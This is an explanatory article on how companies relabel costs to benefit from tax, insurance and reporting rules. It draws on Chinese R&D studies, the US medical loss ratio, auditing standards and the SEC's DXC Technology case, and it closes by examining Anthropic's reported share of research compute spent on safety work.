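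### The share of research that companies relabeled

To get from the drops to a share, the researchers built a structural model, a set of equations for how a company decides, whose unknown quantities they estimated from the data. In the model a company can stay below the notch or move up to it. If it moves up, it chooses how much of the extra research will be real and how much relabeled. Real research makes the company more productive later, but it costs a lot if the company has few good projects. Relabeling avoids that cost and carries a risk of punishment. For each unit of reported research, the expected cost of relabeling a share $\delta$ of it is

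$$\tilde{h}(\delta) = \frac{e^{\eta\delta} - 1}{\eta}.$$

The cost of relabeling is low for small exaggerations and rises quickly for larger ones, at a rate set by the parameter $\eta$. The estimate of $\eta$ in the full model was about 6.8. At that value, relabeling a little more costs 3.6 times as much for a company that already relabels 24 percent as for one that relabels 5 percent.

Chen and colleagues simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model until the simulated companies resembled real ones in their distribution around the notch, their productivity and the drop in their administrative expenses. They used only large companies, which account for more than 80 percent of research spending. In the simulation, relabeled expenses made up an average of 24.2 percent of reported research, ranging from 4.3 percent for the company at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth.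 Companies with the fewest worthwhile projects relabeled the most.

In the model, only companies that move up to the notch have a reason to relabel, so the 24.2 percent applies to them and not to Chinese industry in general. It is a share of all the research they reported, and relabeling made up a much larger share of the increase. The median company that moved up raised its real research by 16.4 percent. If it started at 100 and relabeled at the average rate, its real research would rise to 116.4 and its reported research to 153.6. About 37 of the reported increase of 53.6, or more than two thirds, would be relabeled spending. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average.

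Earlier versions of the research gave different estimates. In an article under the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attributed 45 percent of the increase in research intensity to relabeling. The VoxEU summary, based on a 2018 draft, gave a share of about 30 percent. Both figures are shares of the increase, so they are comparable to the two thirds, not the 24.2 percent. Estimates for the same program, using the same kind of tax data, have ranged from under a third to over two thirds, depending on the method.

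The tax cut also increased real research, by 10 percent at the tenth percentile of companies that moved up and by 29 percent at the ninetieth. The model implies that doubling real research raises a company's productivity by about 9 percent. An increase in a rewarded category can be partly real and partly relabeled, even within one company.

### Why a notch can beat a tax credit

Economists usually advise against notches, because a company just short of the threshold can gain a lot for almost nothing, while one far below it has no incentive to do more research. The common alternative is a tax credit worth a fixed fraction of research spending, often only the part above a company's past level. Chen and colleagues simulated replacing the Chinese program with a credit like the American one, at 20 percent of research spending above the past level. They compared how much tax revenue each policy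 lost per unit of additional real research.

| Policy | Relabeled share of reported research | Cost measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese notch program | 24.2% | about 2.5 |
| Tax credit, no relabeling | 0% | 0.15 |
| Tax credit, moderate relabeling | 13.85% | 2.5 |
| Tax credit, relabeling as common as under the notch | 24% | 4.13 |

The credit is far cheaper than the notch if companies relabel nothing, but more expensive if they relabel as much as they do under the notch. A credit of this size leads companies to do very little extra research, yet they also receive it for everything they relabel. Suppose a company does 100 units of real research and the credit raises that to 101.2. If relabeled expenses make up 24 percent of what it reports, it reports about 133. After tax, the credit is worth 15 percent of the excess over 100, so the government pays about 5 for 1.2 extra units of real research,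 or a little over 4 per unit.

The comparison depends on whether relabeling would be that common under a credit. Chen and colleagues argue that a credit gives every company with research spending a reason to relabel, so the tax authority has to spread its auditors thinly and each company runs less risk of being caught. Under the notch, only the companies that apply need checking, and each of them goes through a special audit. This is plausible, but they assumed the 24 percent figure for the credit rather than observing it. When they simulated a credit with the audit risk they estimated for the notch program, companies did not relabel at all. The notch's advantage therefore comes from concentrated auditing and would presumably disappear without the audits.

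Larger rewards increase relabeling in either case. In the simulations, a bigger tax cut or a lower threshold drew in companies with fewer good projects, which were the most inclined to relabel. With the notch at 6 percent, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points.

### Indirect costs and the US research credit

The United States has a research tax credit like the one Chen and colleagues simulated. Companies can claim a regular credit of 20 percent or choose an alternative of 14 percent (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, 2026). In *Limits of tax regulation* (2019), Laplante, Skaife and colleagues looked for companies that use ambiguity in the tax rules to classify indirect costs as research. Indirect costs, such as management or a shared building, support several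 activities at once. Part of them may belong to research, and deciding how much leaves room for judgment.

Laplante and colleagues call the practice "strategic R&D classification". A typical difference between companies in how much they did it (one standard deviation) was associated with a 1.7 percent reduction in the effective tax rate shown in the accounts and a 1.5 percent reduction in the rate based on taxes paid in cash. These reductions alone could just mean that companies with a lot of honest research pay less tax. But the companies that classified more aggressively also recorded larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits, which American accounting rules require when a company has claimed a tax saving that the authorities may disallow. Those liabilities are closer to evidence of what managers knew than a regression on core earnings is, though a company can make an uncertain claim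 honestly.

*Tax incentives and upward R&D manipulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion for a different tax break, a deduction for research spending, using data on listed companies in China from 2007 to 2018. Companies that saved more tax through the deduction reported more research than expected. The effect was stronger among companies without high-tech status, which makes sense because they are taxed at 25 percent rather than 15, so the same deduction saves them more. He, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to identify the particular strategy a company uses to inflate its research figure.

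### A separate line in the income statement

Companies may relabel costs even when no money depends directly on the category. Until 2018, listed companies in China included research in administrative expenses and gave the amount in the notes to the accounts. In June 2018 the Ministry of Finance told them to show it as a separate line in the income statement. Investors could already find the figure, so in principle the change gave them no new information.

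But readers pay more attention to information that is displayed prominently. For an experiment in *The Improvement of the Presentation Format of R&D Expense*, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave investors accounts that listed research spending either on its own line or within administrative expenses. The separate line made companies with high research spending more attractive to investors and companies with low research spending less attractive. A manager who expects this reaction has a reason to report more research.

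Mohanram, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Does Financial Information Presentation Format Matter?*, studied what companies did across 15,618 firm-years from 2015 to 2020. Reported research spending averaged 1.86 percent of total assets in the three years before the change and 2.24 percent in the three years after. Because the rule applied to every listed company at once, there was no unaffected group to compare with, and research spending might have grown anyway. The closest substitute is state-owned companies, whose managers are not evaluated on the share price. Reported research spending rose by 0.10 percentage points at those companies and by 0.48 percentage points at the others.

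More research spending should produce more inventions, but after the change, companies' reported research spending became less closely linked to the number of patents they applied for. The amount of research spending that companies recorded as an asset, because they expected it to bring future benefits, hardly changed. Mohanram and colleagues concluded that at least part of the increase was ordinary administrative expenses relabeled as research.

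The most direct evidence comes from research spending for 2017, which companies published twice, first in the notes and then in the income statement of the 2018 annual report, which had to include the 2017 figures. The two amounts should have been identical but often were not. Because the companies had already reported a figure, the researchers did not have to predict what it should have been. Companies in industries with high research spending revised the figure upward by more, and the researchers found that managers had moved administrative expenses into research that they had not originally counted as research.

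This test has limits too, some of which Mohanram and colleagues point out. It covers one year, and Chinese companies have some freedom to revise the previous year's figures. State-owned companies showed the same pattern as the others, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on share prices. A new heading could also lead an honest accountant to reread the definition of research and apply it more broadly.

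Companies may instead have started real but poor research projects to satisfy investors, which would also explain the low number of patents. Mohanram told the Rotman Insights Hub, in *Can more transparency result in greater innovation?*, that this is impossible to rule out. Total spending doesn't settle the question. If companies had only moved costs, their other selling and administrative expenses should have fallen relative to assets, but these rose by about 8 percent, compared with 20 percent for research. The Chinese notch study has better evidence on this point because it found that spending did fall in the category the costs would have come from.

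Investors seem to have noticed the relabeling. The extra market value associated with each unit of reported research fell by about half after the change, mainly among companies not owned by the state. This discount falls on honest companies too, because investors can't tell which companies have relabeled. A company that refuses to relabel appears to do less research than its competitors, and investors give its genuine research less credit than before. That may explain why research rose most where competitors reported a lot of it. In the published version, which has the same main title, Mohanram, Sun and colleagues (2025) add that the increase was smaller in companies with more institutional investment. Abernathy and colleagues had found the opposite association for special items. Professional investors may be better at questioning a research figure than at tracing an ordinary expense into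 a restructuring charge.

### The medical loss ratio

American health insurers work under a rule that is very close in form to a safety share. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 sets a minimum for the medical loss ratio, the fraction of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' health:

$$\text{medical loss ratio} = \frac{\text{claims} + \text{quality improvement}}{\text{premiums} - \text{taxes and fees}}$$

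The minimum is 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. Claims are payments for treatment. Quality improvement covers activities meant to improve care, such as programs to prevent hospital readmissions, reduce medical errors or encourage healthier habits. Everything else, including administration, marketing and profit, must come out of the remaining 20 or 15 percent.

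Suppose an insurer in the individual market has premiums of 1,000 after taxes and fees. It pays claims of 770 and spends 10 on quality improvement, so its ratio is 78 percent and it owes refunds of 20. If it now counts 15 of office costs as quality improvement, the ratio rises to 79.5 percent and the refund falls to 5. Each unit it relabels reduces the refund by one unit until the ratio reaches the 80 percent minimum, after which relabeling saves nothing. Because the gain is gradual, unlike the jump at a Chinese notch, an insurer benefits from relabeling even if it never reaches 80 percent.

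Claims are relatively easy to check, since each corresponds to a patient and a bill. The quality category is smaller and vaguer. In the *Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023*, a 2022 rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that federal examiners had found wide differences in the costs insurers counted in this category. Some insurers had included part of their general overhead, such as office rent and maintenance, human resources, executives' salaries, computer systems, travel and entertainment, company parties, and the marketing of their own policies.

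Most of these costs have some connection with quality improvement. The nurses who run a program for diabetic patients need desks, computers and someone to handle their pay. But a company can attribute a share of almost any cost to almost any activity this way, and the older wording set no clear limit. The examinations are therefore stronger evidence of how far insurers stretched the category than of deliberate misreporting. They also provide no estimate of how much of the industry's reported quality spending was overhead.

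The 2022 rule limited the category to spending *directly related* to activities that improve the quality of care. The salary of a nurse in the diabetes program still counts, but a share of the head office's rent does not. Excluding the rent loses some accuracy, since the program could not operate without an office, but it lets an examiner check a cost by asking what the money bought, instead of judging whether the insurer divided its overhead reasonably. For mixed cases, such as a manager who spends half her time on quality programs, the examiner still needs records of what people did.

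Examiners had also found that some insurers counted bonuses to doctors and hospitals as claims, though the bonuses had little to do with the quality of care and mainly raised the ratio. That money went to the providers instead of back to customers. If the insurer and the hospital belong to the same group, the group keeps the money. The 2022 rule lets insurers count such bonuses only if they tie them to clearly defined, documented and objectively measurable standards.

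In 2018 the department also began letting insurers report a flat 0.8 percent of premiums as quality spending instead of adding up what they spent. An insurer that takes the flat allowance gains nothing by relabeling other costs, because the amount doesn't depend on what it counts. But the allowance also gives credit to insurers that do almost nothing to improve quality. Insurers that can justify more than 0.8 percent will still itemize, so examiners will still have claims to check, but mainly the larger ones.

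### When one route closes

Tighter rules for one category may push costs into another. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) studied a case of this in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*. Many American companies publish an adjusted earnings figure next to the official one, leaving out costs they consider unrepresentative. Around 2000, critics increasingly said that companies were leaving out ordinary costs as well. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued warnings and then, in 2003, rules that require a company to show how its adjusted figure differs from the official one.

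The study tested whether the excluded costs helped to predict lower earnings in later years, which a true one-off cost should not do. On this measure, the exclusions improved after the SEC intervened. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings altogether had been among those with the worst exclusions. So far, the rules appear to have worked as the SEC intended.

The researchers then divided the exclusions into special items and everything else. The improvement did not extend to special items, which had become more likely to recur than before. This suggests that managers had begun to classify ordinary expenses as special items. An adjusted figure that leaves out an item reported as unusual is easier to defend than one that leaves out, say, part of the wage bill. The new rules made it riskier to exclude ordinary costs openly but did much less to limit what a company could call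 unusual.

The study compares two periods, and companies also went through a recession and several accounting scandals in those years. Special items might have become more persistent because restructurings took longer. The study also does not trace any individual cost from one heading to the other. But the result fits that of Abernathy and colleagues, who found more classification shifting where accrual manipulation was harder. It also suggests that the shifting was only partial, since the exclusions did improve overall.

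## How auditors and regulators find misclassified costs

Auditors and regulators can examine evidence that outside researchers never see. An auditor can pick an entry in the restructuring charges account and ask for the bill and the reason behind it. A regulator with legal powers can also read the emails in which employees argued about the entry. Some misclassified costs still get past them. Auditors miss some and decide that others don't matter.

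### The tests an auditor performs

When managers publish accounts, they implicitly claim that the recorded transactions happened, that none are missing, and that each is recorded at the right amount, in the right year and under the right heading. Auditors call these claims assertions, and the one about headings is classification. Under ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), the Singaporean version of the international standard on audit risk, an auditor assesses the risk of error for each assertion and uses the result to choose the type, timing and extent of the tests. The assessment covers inherent risk, which is how prone a figure is to error before anyone checks it, and control risk, which is the chance that the company's own checks will miss the error. A restructuring charge has a high inherent risk of misclassification because the severance pay in it looks just like what a company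 owes in any other year.

An auditor would naturally start with the company's written policy for the category, which provides a standard for testing the entries. A good policy for restructuring charges lists the costs that qualify, the people who approve them and the records they must keep. The auditor checks whether the policy agrees with the accounting rules and with the company's description of the category to readers. Without a policy, employees will apply their own definitions, and the auditor will struggle to tell whether a misclassification was deliberate.

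The auditor then samples entries and traces each one to its supporting documents. To find costs that do not belong in special items, the auditor has to sample special items, because a sample of office expenses would contain only the costs that had stayed there. An invoice shows the amount, date and supplier, but a bill for "professional services" could belong to a merger or to the annual tax return, so the auditor may also need the contract. Salaries have no invoice, and a time record may be the only link between a person's pay and a project. Computing logs raise a similar problem when they show which machines ran but not why.

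Some audit teams check the amount of a cost but not its classification. Ciferi's *What is the classification assertion?*, an unofficial online glossary for auditors, describes teams that match development costs to invoices and count this as a test of classification too.

Take the company in the worked example, which moved 20 of administrative expenses into special items and so reported 70 instead of 50. Suppose the auditor samples entries worth 14 and finds that 4 of this paid for ordinary office costs. If the sample is representative, the same fraction of the whole account is wrong:

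$$\frac{4}{14} \times 70 = 20.$$

Auditors call this a projected misstatement. The estimate is poor if most of the shifted cost is in a few large entries that the sample missed.

Auditors can test a whole category more roughly by comparing its share of sales from year to year. In the example, administrative expenses fall from 25 to 23 percent of sales, while special items rise from 5 to 7 percent. If the company has the same offices and staff as last year, the auditor will want to know why administrative expenses fell relative to sales. Like McVay's model, this comparison mainly detects temporary shifting.

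Auditors also look at late manual entries. Most entries arise automatically from purchases and payroll, so one that an employee types in after the end of the quarter to move a cost from one heading to another deserves a closer look. The auditor checks who made it, who approved it and what explanation they gave. Late entries are a sensible place to search because researchers have found more shifting in the fourth quarter. But Abernathy and colleagues point out that managers can shift costs outside the accounting system. A company that publishes adjusted earnings can leave an expense where it is in the ledger and add it to a list of exclusions in a spreadsheet, which leaves no journal entry for the auditor to find.

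Auditors can also ask who gains from the subtotal. The company may be close to an analyst forecast or a limit in a loan agreement, and managers may gain personally. Joo and Chamberlain (2016), in *The Effects of Governance on Classification Shifting and Compensation Shielding*, note that chief executives' pay typically depends less on special charges than on earnings before those charges, and that some companies' pay policies explicitly use earnings before special charges. Moving a cost into special items can then raise the bonus of the person responsible for the accounts. A motive helps the auditor decide which account to sample, though it does not prove that any entry is wrong.

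### When an error counts as immaterial

An auditor who finds a misclassified cost does not always make the company move it back. It depends on whether the error is material, meaning that the auditor expects its size or nature to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts.

*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the UK version of an international standard, published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, covers how auditors handle the errors they find. It counts a wrong classification as a misstatement, as well as a wrong amount. The auditor lists all errors that are not clearly trivial and asks managers to correct them. If managers refuse, the auditor has to find out why, decide whether the remaining errors are material, alone or together, and report them to the people who oversee the company. Managers must also state in writing whether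 they believe the remaining errors are immaterial. They may add that they do not consider an item an error, which is easy to argue when its classification is borderline.

The standard allows an auditor to conclude that a classification error is immaterial to the accounts as a whole even if it exceeds the level that applies to other errors. The auditor has to consider the error's effect on loan covenants (conditions that a borrower must meet), individual lines, subtotals and key ratios, so a shift that leaves profit unchanged can still be material. The standard's only example is a misclassification between two balance sheet lines that is small relative to both lines and affects neither the income statement nor any key ratio. Moving office costs into special items doesn't fit this example because it changes the income statement, a subtotal and a margin. An older text in Chartered Accountants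 Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* has the same wording for the allowance.

The standard still leaves the decision to the auditor's judgment and sets no amounts. An auditor who thinks readers rely on core earnings will treat a shift strictly, while one who thinks they look mainly at profit might let it pass.

The US SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected the habit of treating any error below 5 percent as immaterial. It accepted a percentage as a first step but said companies and auditors should also consider the circumstances. A small error may be material if it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, masks a trend, keeps the company within a loan covenant or increases managers' pay. Several of these are common motives for classification shifting. The bulletin sets out the views of the SEC's staff and is not itself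 a binding rule.

Suppose the company in the example has true core earnings of 150, analysts forecast 153, and the company moves only 4 of office costs into special items. Five percent of its profit of 100 is 5, so the error falls below the rule of thumb. But the company now reports core earnings of 154 and seems to have beaten the forecast. An auditor following the bulletin has to take that into account. The British standard has much the same effect, because the FRC includes forecasts, managers' pay and masked trends among the circumstances that can make a small error material.

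Both texts also reject the argument that two errors cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are still materially misstated even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit. The SEC staff also asked auditors to add up all the errors that affect each subtotal, so five separate shifts of 4 count as an overstatement of core earnings by 20.

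The SEC staff took a stricter view of deliberate errors. Managers who shift a small cost on purpose presumably believe that readers will care about the result, and that belief is evidence that the error is material. Even an immaterial error may be unlawful if it is intentional, because American law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". An auditor who discovers such a violation must make sure that the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, knows about it. However, the staff accepted that a company might not be breaking this law if it leaves an item uncorrected when reasonable people could disagree about the right treatment. A vague category therefore makes an error harder to prove and weakens the company's duty to correct it.

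*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, uses data from the American audit regulator to study the materiality thresholds that auditors actually use. The thresholds were associated with several measures of a company's size, including its income, revenue and assets, and did not seem to come simply from rules such as 5 percent of pre-tax income. An average shift would probably fall below them, so an auditor who looked only at size would let it pass. McVay's main estimate implies that a company with special items of 5 percent of sales shifts about 0.1 percent of sales. If the company's profit is 10 percent of sales, a threshold of 5 percent of profit is 0.5 percent of sales, nearly five times the amount shifted.

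### Amounts on the face of the accounts and in the notes

The amount of error that auditors tolerate also depends on how a company presents its figures. American rules leave companies more freedom than international standards do to combine expenses into a few large lines. *Financial statement disaggregation decisions and auditors' tolerance for misstatement* (Libby and Brown, 2013) tested whether voluntarily splitting these lines into smaller ones makes auditors stricter. Experienced auditors judged which errors a client would have to correct when the figures were combined, shown separately on the face of the income statement, or shown separately in the notes.

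The auditors required correction of smaller errors when the figures were separate. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, since an error of 4 is 1.6 percent of administrative expenses of 250 but 20 percent of a separate line for legal costs of 20. The auditors also expected the SEC to look harder at uncorrected errors in separate figures. *The effects of financial statement disaggregation on audit pricing* (2022) adds that auditors in the same experiment thought investors might rely more on the separate figures, and places this within wider research showing that such figures give investors more relevant information.

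When the same breakdown appeared in the notes, the effect was much weaker. In an earlier experiment, Libby, Nelson and Hunton (2006) also found that audit partners were more willing to waive corrections to amounts that companies disclose only in the notes. If Chinese auditors behave like those in the experiments, the 2018 rule that gave research its own line in the income statement made them less tolerant of errors in that figure. But the rule also gave managers a stronger reason to relabel costs, and any added strictness from auditors was apparently not enough to offset it.

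Libby and Brown also found that the auditors disagreed about whether a separate line is a relevant benchmark for materiality, and about what the guidance required. So two competent auditors could give different answers about the same misplaced cost. Libby and Brown saw this as a possible deficiency in the guidance, which has traditionally aimed at consistent practice.

An experiment can isolate the effect of presentation because everything else about the company stays the same. But it leaves out the client who pays the auditor's fee and argues against a correction. It also starts with an error the auditor already knows about, so it does not measure how often auditors find misclassified costs.

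### Whether better auditors and boards reduce shifting

Auditors seem to react to classification shifting. *Auditors' Response to Classification Shifting* (Dao and Xu, 2017) used American data and found that companies that shifted more paid higher audit fees, waited longer for the audit report and received more modified opinions, which depart from the standard clean report. Dao, Xu and Pham (2021) later found that auditors of such companies also resigned more often. These companies were more likely to have other errors in their accounts for the year of the shifting and to announce corrections later.

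These results count against McVay's expectation that shifting attracts little scrutiny. But struggling companies shift more and also worry auditors for other reasons, so shifting may not explain the whole association. The researchers also measured shifting in published accounts, which the auditors had already checked. If the measure is right, the auditors charged more for a risky client but didn't remove the misclassification.

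It is harder to establish whether stricter oversight prevents shifting, because well-run companies differ from others in many ways. Joo and Chamberlain tried to address this problem with American data from 1995 to 2012. Around 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and related rules required companies to have more independent directors. A difference-in-differences test compares the change in shifting at companies that had to change their boards with the change at companies that already met the standard. As an invented example, suppose estimated shifting fell from 3 to 2 cents per dollar of special items at the first group and from 3 to 2.5 cents at the second. The half-cent fall at the second group is treated as the general trend, and the additional half-cent fall at the first group is the estimated effect of board independence.

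Joo and Chamberlain found that board independence and the Act had almost no effect in this test. But when they compared companies with one another in a larger sample, those that scored higher on a broad governance index shifted less. Changes to or from one of the Big Four, the four largest audit networks, were also associated with shifting in the expected direction.

The first test handles hidden differences between companies better, but its sample was relatively small, so it might have missed a modest effect. It also covers only independence, while the index includes other features of governance. The accounting rules for restructuring charges also became stricter in 2002, which could have changed shifting at the same time as the boards changed.

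There is also a theoretical reason to expect a weak result. Closer oversight makes misreporting riskier, which should discourage it. But a board that trusts the figures more can tie the chief executive's pay more closely to them, which gives the executive more to gain from distorting them. In the models that Joo and Chamberlain cite, either effect can be stronger. They found more consistent evidence that better governance makes pay more sensitive to special charges that probably contain ordinary expenses. A board may therefore reduce a manager's reward for shifting without stopping it.

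The evidence on auditors also conflicts. Abernathy and colleagues found no detectable difference between companies with large auditors and other companies, whereas Joo and Chamberlain found one when companies changed auditor. Differences between clients may explain part of the conflict, since large auditors tend to have large clients. Studying the same company before and after it changes auditor gives a closer comparison, although companies rarely change auditors at random.

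*The effect of client-auditor mismatches on earnings management using classification shifting* (Luo, Yu and Jin, 2026) compares each company's auditor with the kind it would be expected to have. Among companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2008 to 2022, those with a higher-tier auditor than expected did less classification shifting, and those with a lower-tier auditor did more. The auditor's expertise in the client's industry accounted for part of this association, and strong internal controls also limited shifting. However, a company that already intends to shift can choose a weaker auditor to get lenient treatment, so the mismatch may result from that intention rather than cause the shifting.

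Newly appointed auditors may find shifting particularly hard to detect because they know less about how the client classified its costs before. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied Korean private companies from 2001 to 2016 and found that those with debt shifted more successfully when they had a new auditor from outside the Big Four. Companies without debt showed no sign of shifting, and those that had issued bonds to the public showed more than those with only private loans. This fits the idea that managers shift costs when an outside reader, such as a lender, relies on the subtotal.

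The audit committee's composition may also matter. *Audit quality and classification shifting* covers 2,110 firm-years in the United Kingdom and Germany from 2010 to 2019. Companies shifted less when the committee had members with financial expertise, and when it had female members. Larger committees were associated with more shifting in Germany and made no difference in the United Kingdom, so adding members does not seem to help.

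Most of this evidence links competent auditors and committees to less shifting, but the test with the best controls found almost no effect. All these studies also measure shifting with statistical models of core earnings or similar estimates, which have the same weaknesses as McVay's model.

### The case against DXC Technology

Enforcement cases avoid those weaknesses because investigators can see the individual costs. The SEC has brought several against companies that reported ordinary expenses as one-off. Abernathy and colleagues mention the cases against Dell, Symbol Technologies and SafeNet. A more recent case, against DXC Technology, shows how a company can misclassify costs for years without anyone planning it.

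Computer Sciences Corporation merged with most of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's services business in April 2017 to form DXC, an American information technology company. Alongside its official profit, DXC published an adjusted figure that excluded "transaction, separation and integration-related" costs. It told investors that these costs covered integration planning, financing and advisory fees for the merger and other acquisitions, and the separation of its US public sector business. The SEC found in a settled order, *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), that DXC had negligently included tens of millions of dollars of other expenses among these costs. The misleading reports ran from 2018 to early 2020.

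The largest item that the SEC described in detail was the closure of a data center. Over six consecutive quarters, DXC classified more than $38 million of the cost of moving the center's operations to another site as integration costs. The company would have had to pay for a move even without the merger, because the landlord had already told Computer Sciences that it would redevelop the property and not renew the lease. The label looked reasonable because the two sites had belonged to different companies before the merger.

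Other costs fit the description even less. DXC included internal salaries, part of the fees for its annual audit, the cost of complying with a new accounting rule on leases, and part of a settlement with a dismissed executive. It also included fees for consultants looking for unclaimed research tax credits. The finance staff said the consultants were standardizing the merged company's tax method, but the consultants' contract didn't include that work.

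#### Missing rules and records

DXC had no written policy for deciding which costs qualified. Its controllers' department, which was responsible for external reports, circulated numerous drafts of one during the 2018 financial year, including to the outside auditor, but the company never adopted any of them. Business units proposed costs for the category, and a separate financial planning group approved them. Approved costs were left out of a unit's internal profit figures, so units could make themselves look more profitable by proposing costs.

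The planning group did not require a unit to explain in writing why a cost qualified, how it related to a transaction, how large it would be, or how long it would last. The group did not consistently record its own reasons either. Once it approved a cost, the label could stay from year to year, even after the employees who knew its history had left. For the data center, the SEC found no record of a request, an evaluation, or a reason for the approval.

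The controllers were supposed to provide a second check, but after each quarter they received a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines and no project descriptions, and had little time to review it. Some of the planning staff thought it was the controllers' job to decide what belonged in the category. The controllers thought the planning group had already examined the costs more carefully than it had. Neither department compared the costs with the public description.

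In an email about the quarter that ended in September 2018, an assistant controller at DXC questioned $19 million of internal labor and $5.2 million of tax expense, writing, "I know I bring this up every quarter". No one provided the requested breakdown by project. The assistant controller repeated the concern in an internal survey that managers completed to support the company's reports, but only after DXC had announced its earnings and one day before it filed the quarterly report. The same thing happened the next quarter.

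DXC began to review the costs earlier in the first quarter of 2019, but it still had no policy, and some of the answers it received were wrong or incomplete. When the assistant controller asked about the data center, she or he was told that the company was combining two older facilities after the merger. The SEC called this "technically correct", but it left out the lease. An auditor who had only that explanation and a genuine invoice could easily have accepted the cost. The landlord's notice from before the merger showed the problem.

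#### Amounts and penalty

The SEC identified three quarters in which the misclassification materially affected adjusted net income. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Quarter | Reported adjusted net income | Minimum overstatement | Share of reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | $573 million | $29 million | 5.1% |
| January–March 2019 | $589 million | $30 million | 5.1% |
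| April–June 2019 | $472 million | $24 million | 5.1% |

All three are just above 5 percent. The SEC's order gave no percentage threshold, and in 1999 its staff had rejected relying exclusively on one. But the assistant controller had also questioned tens of millions of dollars in the last quarter of 2018, and that quarter is not on the list, so the old 5 percent rule of thumb may still influence which errors regulators pursue. The SEC also noted that DXC had itself described the adjusted figures as important to investors and analysts, which made it hard to argue that errors in them did not matter.

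The dispute concerned DXC's adjusted earnings. The assistant controller had noted that the disputed items would not affect the figures under standard accounting rules. Auditors give their opinion on the financial statements, which do not include adjusted earnings of this kind. An ordinary audit would also not cover the share of spending that an AI developer publicly reports as safety work, though the developer could hire someone to check it.

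The SEC did not disclose in its order what led it to investigate. DXC settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid an $8 million penalty, about a tenth of the $83 million minimum overstatement across the three quarters. The SEC did not have to prove intent to mislead investors, because the antifraud provisions it used required only negligence. In the SEC's (2023) announcement of the settlement, enforcement official Mark Cave said that the company's informal procedures "were not up to the task". DXC said in a statement reported by CFO Dive that it had clarified its disclosure, reduced the costs in the category and cooperated fully.

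By the time of the order, DXC had replaced nearly all the senior executives and finance leaders from the period. It also agreed to introduce a policy and new controls within 120 days. Controllers who know the policy must approve and record each classification, and a committee must periodically compare the policy with the public description and the published figures. DXC also promised to deal promptly with critical comments in its internal surveys, where the assistant controller had twice recorded objections that the company did not adequately review.

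## What AI developers have reported as safety work

The SEC could compare the costs DXC excluded with the description DXC had given investors. AI developers have published very few figures for safety work, and only short descriptions of what those figures cover. One of these figures appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. The paper covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction), and how it divides its compute.

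### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic reported that safety work accounted for 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work, but these don't settle how to classify borderline work. Evaluation is the least precise of the three, because a developer tests its models both to find dangers and to see whether they have become better at writing code.

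Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Suppose that out of 1,000 units of compute, 60 went to safety work and another 40 served both aims equally. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the 40 units evenly would give 8 percent, and counting them all as safety would give 10 percent.

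This rule lowers the published figure, which is evidence against any suspicion that Anthropic stretched the category as far as it could. But the rule applies only when a project helps safety and capability about equally. A project that helps safety slightly more presumably counts entirely as safety, so the figure still depends on who decides which aim a project helps more.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the share of compute spent on safety does not directly represent the company's overall safety effort, because safety research needs relatively little compute. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate a slowdown. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

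Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic tracks compute because, in the company's words, it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An evaluator can verify the amount by checking how many hours a group of chips ran, and may be able to match the total to electricity bills. But these checks don't show whether those hours were spent on safety work.

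### Three readings of 12 percent

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. According to Soni, it is the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. Infobae, the Israeli newspaper Globes (*אנתרופיק מציגה*) and The Indian Express (*$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*) read it the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure does not measure safety work.

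Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combines the two figures into a range, with 6 to 12 percent of computing resources going to "safety monitoring". This changes the numerator, because monitoring usually means watching AI systems while they run, which would leave out most alignment and interpretability research. It also changes the denominator, because "computing resources" without a qualifier would include the compute that serves customers.

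The first reading is the most likely because four of the six outlets share it, though they may not have reached it independently. If it is correct, AI-driven research cannot have used more than half of all research compute, because 12 percent of half is already 6 percent of the whole. If AI-driven research used a quarter, for example, safety work would make up 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest, which averages out at 6 percent.

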